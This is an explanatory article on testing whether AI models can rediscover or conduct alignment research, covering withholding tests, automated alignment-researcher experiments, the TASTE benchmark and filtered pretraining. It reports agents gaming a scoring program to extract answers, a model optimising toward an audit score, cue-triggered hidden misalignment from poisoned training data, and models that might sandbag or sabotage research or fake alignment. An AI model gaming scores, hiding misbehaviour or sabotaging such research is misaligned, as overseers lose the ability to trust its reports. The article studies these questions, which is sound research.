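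| Subject of the paper | Hidden claims | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-nano | Any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching values through a written specification | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Whether models notice text inserted into their replies | 12 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Effects of training text about AI | 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Misbehaviour that appears only after a cue | 7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 |
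| Total | 36 | 21.0 | 16.2 | 19.0 | 12.5 | 27 |

Stronger models had no clear lead. Sonnet 4.6 had a higher average score than the more capable Fable 5 on every paper. GPT-5.5 did best overall but was among the worst on the hardest paper. With only four runs per test, most averages have a margin of error of one or two claims, so the ranking is very uncertain.

The hardest paper describes models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and poisonous fish recipes. These models behaved well on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned fish or the sea. The tested models guessed two of the follow-up experiments, which varied the share of harmful recipes and tried to remove the fault with further safety training. Every model missed five claims, all involving inoculation prompting, in which developers explicitly ask for bad behaviour during training so that the model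 won't show it when nobody asks. When the experimenters revealed one of the five claims, three models sometimes found the claim most closely related to it, but none found the two deepest claims in 35 attempts.

The low score could mean that the connection took unusual insight, as the experimenters suggest. But the models missed five of the seven claims because they missed a single idea, so the score partly reflects how Opus 4.8 divided the paper into claims. The prompt also asked for controls, extensions and explanations of the main finding, which may have discouraged the models from making links to a different technique. As with AInstein's puzzles, a proposal can also be good without matching the paper. For example, GPT-5.5 suggested making the fish recipes safe and the others poisonous, which would test whether the effect depends on that particular cue.

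The tests also allowed the models many proposals. With four proposals instead of 64, Fable 5 recovered an average of 0.2 of the eight claims in the easiest paper. A researcher who relied on the longer lists would need to run dozens of experiments or have some way to pick out the best proposals.

More fundamentally, the experimenters told the model each paper's main discovery. Their test therefore measures how well a model plans the work that follows a good idea, which is part of research, but not whether the model could have come up with the idea.

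### A dispute over what the models remembered

The experimenters relied on the papers having appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They also showed each model the shortened paper and asked whether the model recognised it. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 said they recognised *Alignment Pretraining*, so the experimenters excluded both models from that paper's combined total.

A critic pointed out that it was almost impossible for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 to have seen the paper in training. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, two months before the paper first appeared, and Sonnet 4.6's cutoff was May 2025. The experimenters agreed that they had reported the wrong cutoff dates and that the two models had probably hallucinated recognising the paper.

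They then gave each model the papers' titles and asked for the authors' surnames. *Alignment Pretraining* has six authors, and no model named any of them. Three models named four of the fish recipe paper's five authors, but those four had written a well-known earlier paper on the subject, so the models could have guessed. The critic preferred to give a model the title and authors, ask for details of the findings, and compare its answers with guesses by a model that certainly hasn't read the paper. That is a better check, because a model can know a paper's results without knowing who wrote it.

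Both sides think memorisation probably doesn't explain the results. The critic noted that Fable 5's training data could include *Alignment Pretraining*. But Fable recovered only half of that paper's hidden claims, so if it recalled the paper, that doesn't seem to have helped much.

### Claude as an alignment researcher

Anthropic has more direct evidence from AI agents that do alignment research themselves. In an experiment described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small, weak model teaches a larger one. People might one day have to teach AI systems more capable than themselves in a similar way. The agents had to find training methods that let the larger model outperform its teacher.

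The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

(student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model).

If the weak model is right 60% of the time and a student taught with correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% scores 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000. This is impressive, but the comparison favours the agents because they could submit as many answers as they liked to the scoring program. This meant they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

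They also tried to cheat, for example by changing the answer to a single question and seeing whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries but had not predicted any of the tricks.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new tasks, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. One of the agents' methods made no significant difference when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, well below the best. If so, the failure is weaker evidence against the top method than Anthropic's description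 suggests.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and bias. For each fault, the agents tried to improve three to five public benchmarks at once. The score on one benchmark was

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score),

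and the overall score was the geometric mean of these. If a method closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average would be 40%, but the geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark.

For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never worked on, and the methods chosen for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods probably also made models somewhat worse at following instructions. Those scores fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, though each drop was within the margin of error.

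For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in alignment submitted 30 ideas on seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had no chance to test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best method was the highest scoring of about 150 attempts.

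They also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 was working to raise the score on this audit, so the two versions may differ more in ordinary use than these scores suggest.

### Did the agents have new ideas?

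The agents chose methods, tested them and combined them, so they did more than carry out human instructions. One method from April kept the training examples whose labels agreed with those of examples that were similar in the larger model's internal representation. Wen and colleagues found a few of the agents' ideas alien but describe most as simple and intuitive.

In April, people suggested a different vague starting point to each agent. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human baseline. In August, starting from a human researcher's idea made no clear difference.

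The August agents relied heavily on published work. For flattery, 98% of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. Removing the initial literature review lowered the score on that fault from 29.4% to 20.7%, though this was a single run. The agents produced more novel methods when required to, but in behavioural audits the novel method did much better on one fault and worse on another.

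The two experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can search for ways to reduce a known fault when it has a reliable score, but much weaker evidence that it can notice an unknown fault or find a new way to think about alignment.

### When there is no number to improve

Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with one objective measure of success and says that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. The most important question is whether a powerful system will cause serious harm after its release, which nobody can safely answer by releasing it and waiting. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, then judge how well the results apply to the real system.

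Combining the results is also difficult, because the overall conclusion could be badly wrong even if every paper is sound. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a new model is or isn't secretly working against its developers. Ten papers then each report evidence that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the ten are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰ to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. If they all depend on the same uncertain assumption, they may provide little more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance close to 33%. These numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI researchers trained in the same way could easily share such assumptions.

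Experts often disagree even about which experiments are worth running. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked alignment researchers to score research proposals written by Claude. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussing their disagreements in pairs, they agreed 68% of the time on judgements they felt strongly about. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 comparisons with large score differences, and estimate that researchers agree on these 77% of the time.

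Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices on 60% of these, and nearly every other model was close to chance. The margin of error is around ten points, so even Fable's lead over guessing is uncertain. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter objected that the researchers, unlike the models, could talk to each other before giving their final answers. One of the benchmark's creators agreed that a fairer conclusion would compare the models with pairs of researchers after a discussion.

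Anthropic suggests that generating many ideas could make up for poor judgement about which to pursue. That is plausible when an experiment can quickly show which ideas work, as in weak-to-strong supervision. For conceptual questions, more proposed answers might only give people more to debate.

### What a forecast has to assume

Suppose a leading model with no knowledge of relativity derived it from the evidence available in 1904. A forecaster would still need three further assumptions to conclude that similar models could soon take over alignment research.

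The skill would have to transfer from physics to alignment. Anthropic's results are a reason for caution, since a method that nearly closed the gap in mathematics closed less than half of it in coding. But those results only test how well one method transfers, and a researcher who moves to a new field can devise new methods. Giving the same models withholding tests in several fields would provide better evidence, because it would show whether the models that do well in physics also do well in alignment.

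People, or other AI systems they trust, would also have to recognise good answers. That is a reasonable assumption for experiments with clear outcomes, but much less so for conceptual work. Developers use judgements of quality to train models and to decide which results to act on, so poor judgement could prevent them from getting good research even from a model capable of producing it.

Finally, the tested model would have to resemble the models that do alignment research. Dated models are much smaller than leading models, and unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, so the models that are easiest to test this way are poor stand-ins. Differences in motive could also matter. Carlsmith discusses models that hold back good research or sabotage it because they have goals of their own. A physics test might show such a model's abilities without showing whether it would use them fully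 in research on its own control.

Withholding tests could help to check the assumption about judging answers. Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities can use the model to reach those results. If they can, their method of supervising the model works even for research they can't easily judge themselves. Bowkis and colleagues similarly propose using research completed after a model's training cutoff.

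### A proposed test with a recent alignment idea

A proposed test, which nobody appears to have run, could check whether a model can rediscover a finding from the April 2026 paper on fish recipes. The finding is that training on mixed data can produce a model that passes standard tests but misbehaves when a prompt resembles the harmful part of its training. Earlier work had already shown that a deliberately planted trigger can hide misalignment, so to succeed, the model being tested would have to suggest that misalignment can stay hidden even when nobody plants a trigger.

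Testers would give several models the same research published before May 2025, the earliest cutoff among them. They would ask them which untested problem with this kind of training is most worrying and how to look for it. The prompt wouldn't mention mixed data, hidden misbehaviour or cues. Each model would make 100 separate attempts, with at most three proposals in each.

Testers should use some models with training cutoffs before April 2026, such as Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and some with later cutoffs. They could then tell recall from discovery, as they could with a yearly series of dated models. They would still have to look for drafts, talks and forum posts that described the idea before the paper came out.

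The testers could run the most promising experiments instead of relying on an LLM judge to match proposals to the paper. A model that found a different but real problem would then get credit for it. Alignment researchers who hadn't read the paper could also rank the proposals before the experiments are run, which would show whether people would recognise the right idea without knowing the result.

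To measure general ability, the testers would need perhaps 20 targets, chosen before anyone ran the models. Most would have to be ideas that experiments can check. For a purely conceptual idea, the testers could measure only whether a model reached an argument that experts later found convincing, and the experts might be wrong.

### Models that have read little about AI

A test based on recent papers can use only recent ideas, which usually build on older ones that the models already know. With a model that had never read about alignment, researchers could also test whether it can come up with the older ideas. One of these is that an AI system might behave well during training just to keep its developers from changing its goals.

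Tice and colleagues have built something close to this. They trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch after filtering out most discussion of AI systems, along with text about other intelligent but malevolent machines. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training text, which they replaced with more unflagged text. They kept basic knowledge about AI, so the model should be able to understand questions about how developers train AI systems.

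They filtered the training data to study behaviour. When a question offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the filtered model chose the misaligned one 31% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model of the same size. In a withholding test, the unfiltered model could serve as a control, like talkie's modern twin. If it could explain the target idea and the filtered model couldn't, testers could see how much help the filtered model needed to work the idea out.

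Like GPT-1900's keyword filters, this filter could miss passages that describe the idea in other words. The later training that makes the models conversational also includes examples about safety, so the version from before that stage is the better choice. Some of the remaining text would be fair evidence to reason from. For example, stories about employees who work hard only while the boss is watching contain much of the same idea, and a person who applied them to AI would deserve credit.

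Size is a more serious problem. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is unlikely to do original research, and training a leading model this way would be very expensive. Carlsmith notes that keeping a model from ever reading about alignment would mean departing substantially from the usual training on internet text. In a discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, one commenter wrote that text about AI contains most of the information on which AI actions people consider good or bad. A filtered model might therefore fail because it didn't understand what people were worried about.

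Tice and colleagues have released these models and their training data, but nobody appears to have used the models to test rediscovery. An easy first step would be to ask both models to explain a few basic alignment ideas, which would show whether the unfiltered one can do so well enough to make the comparison worthwhile.
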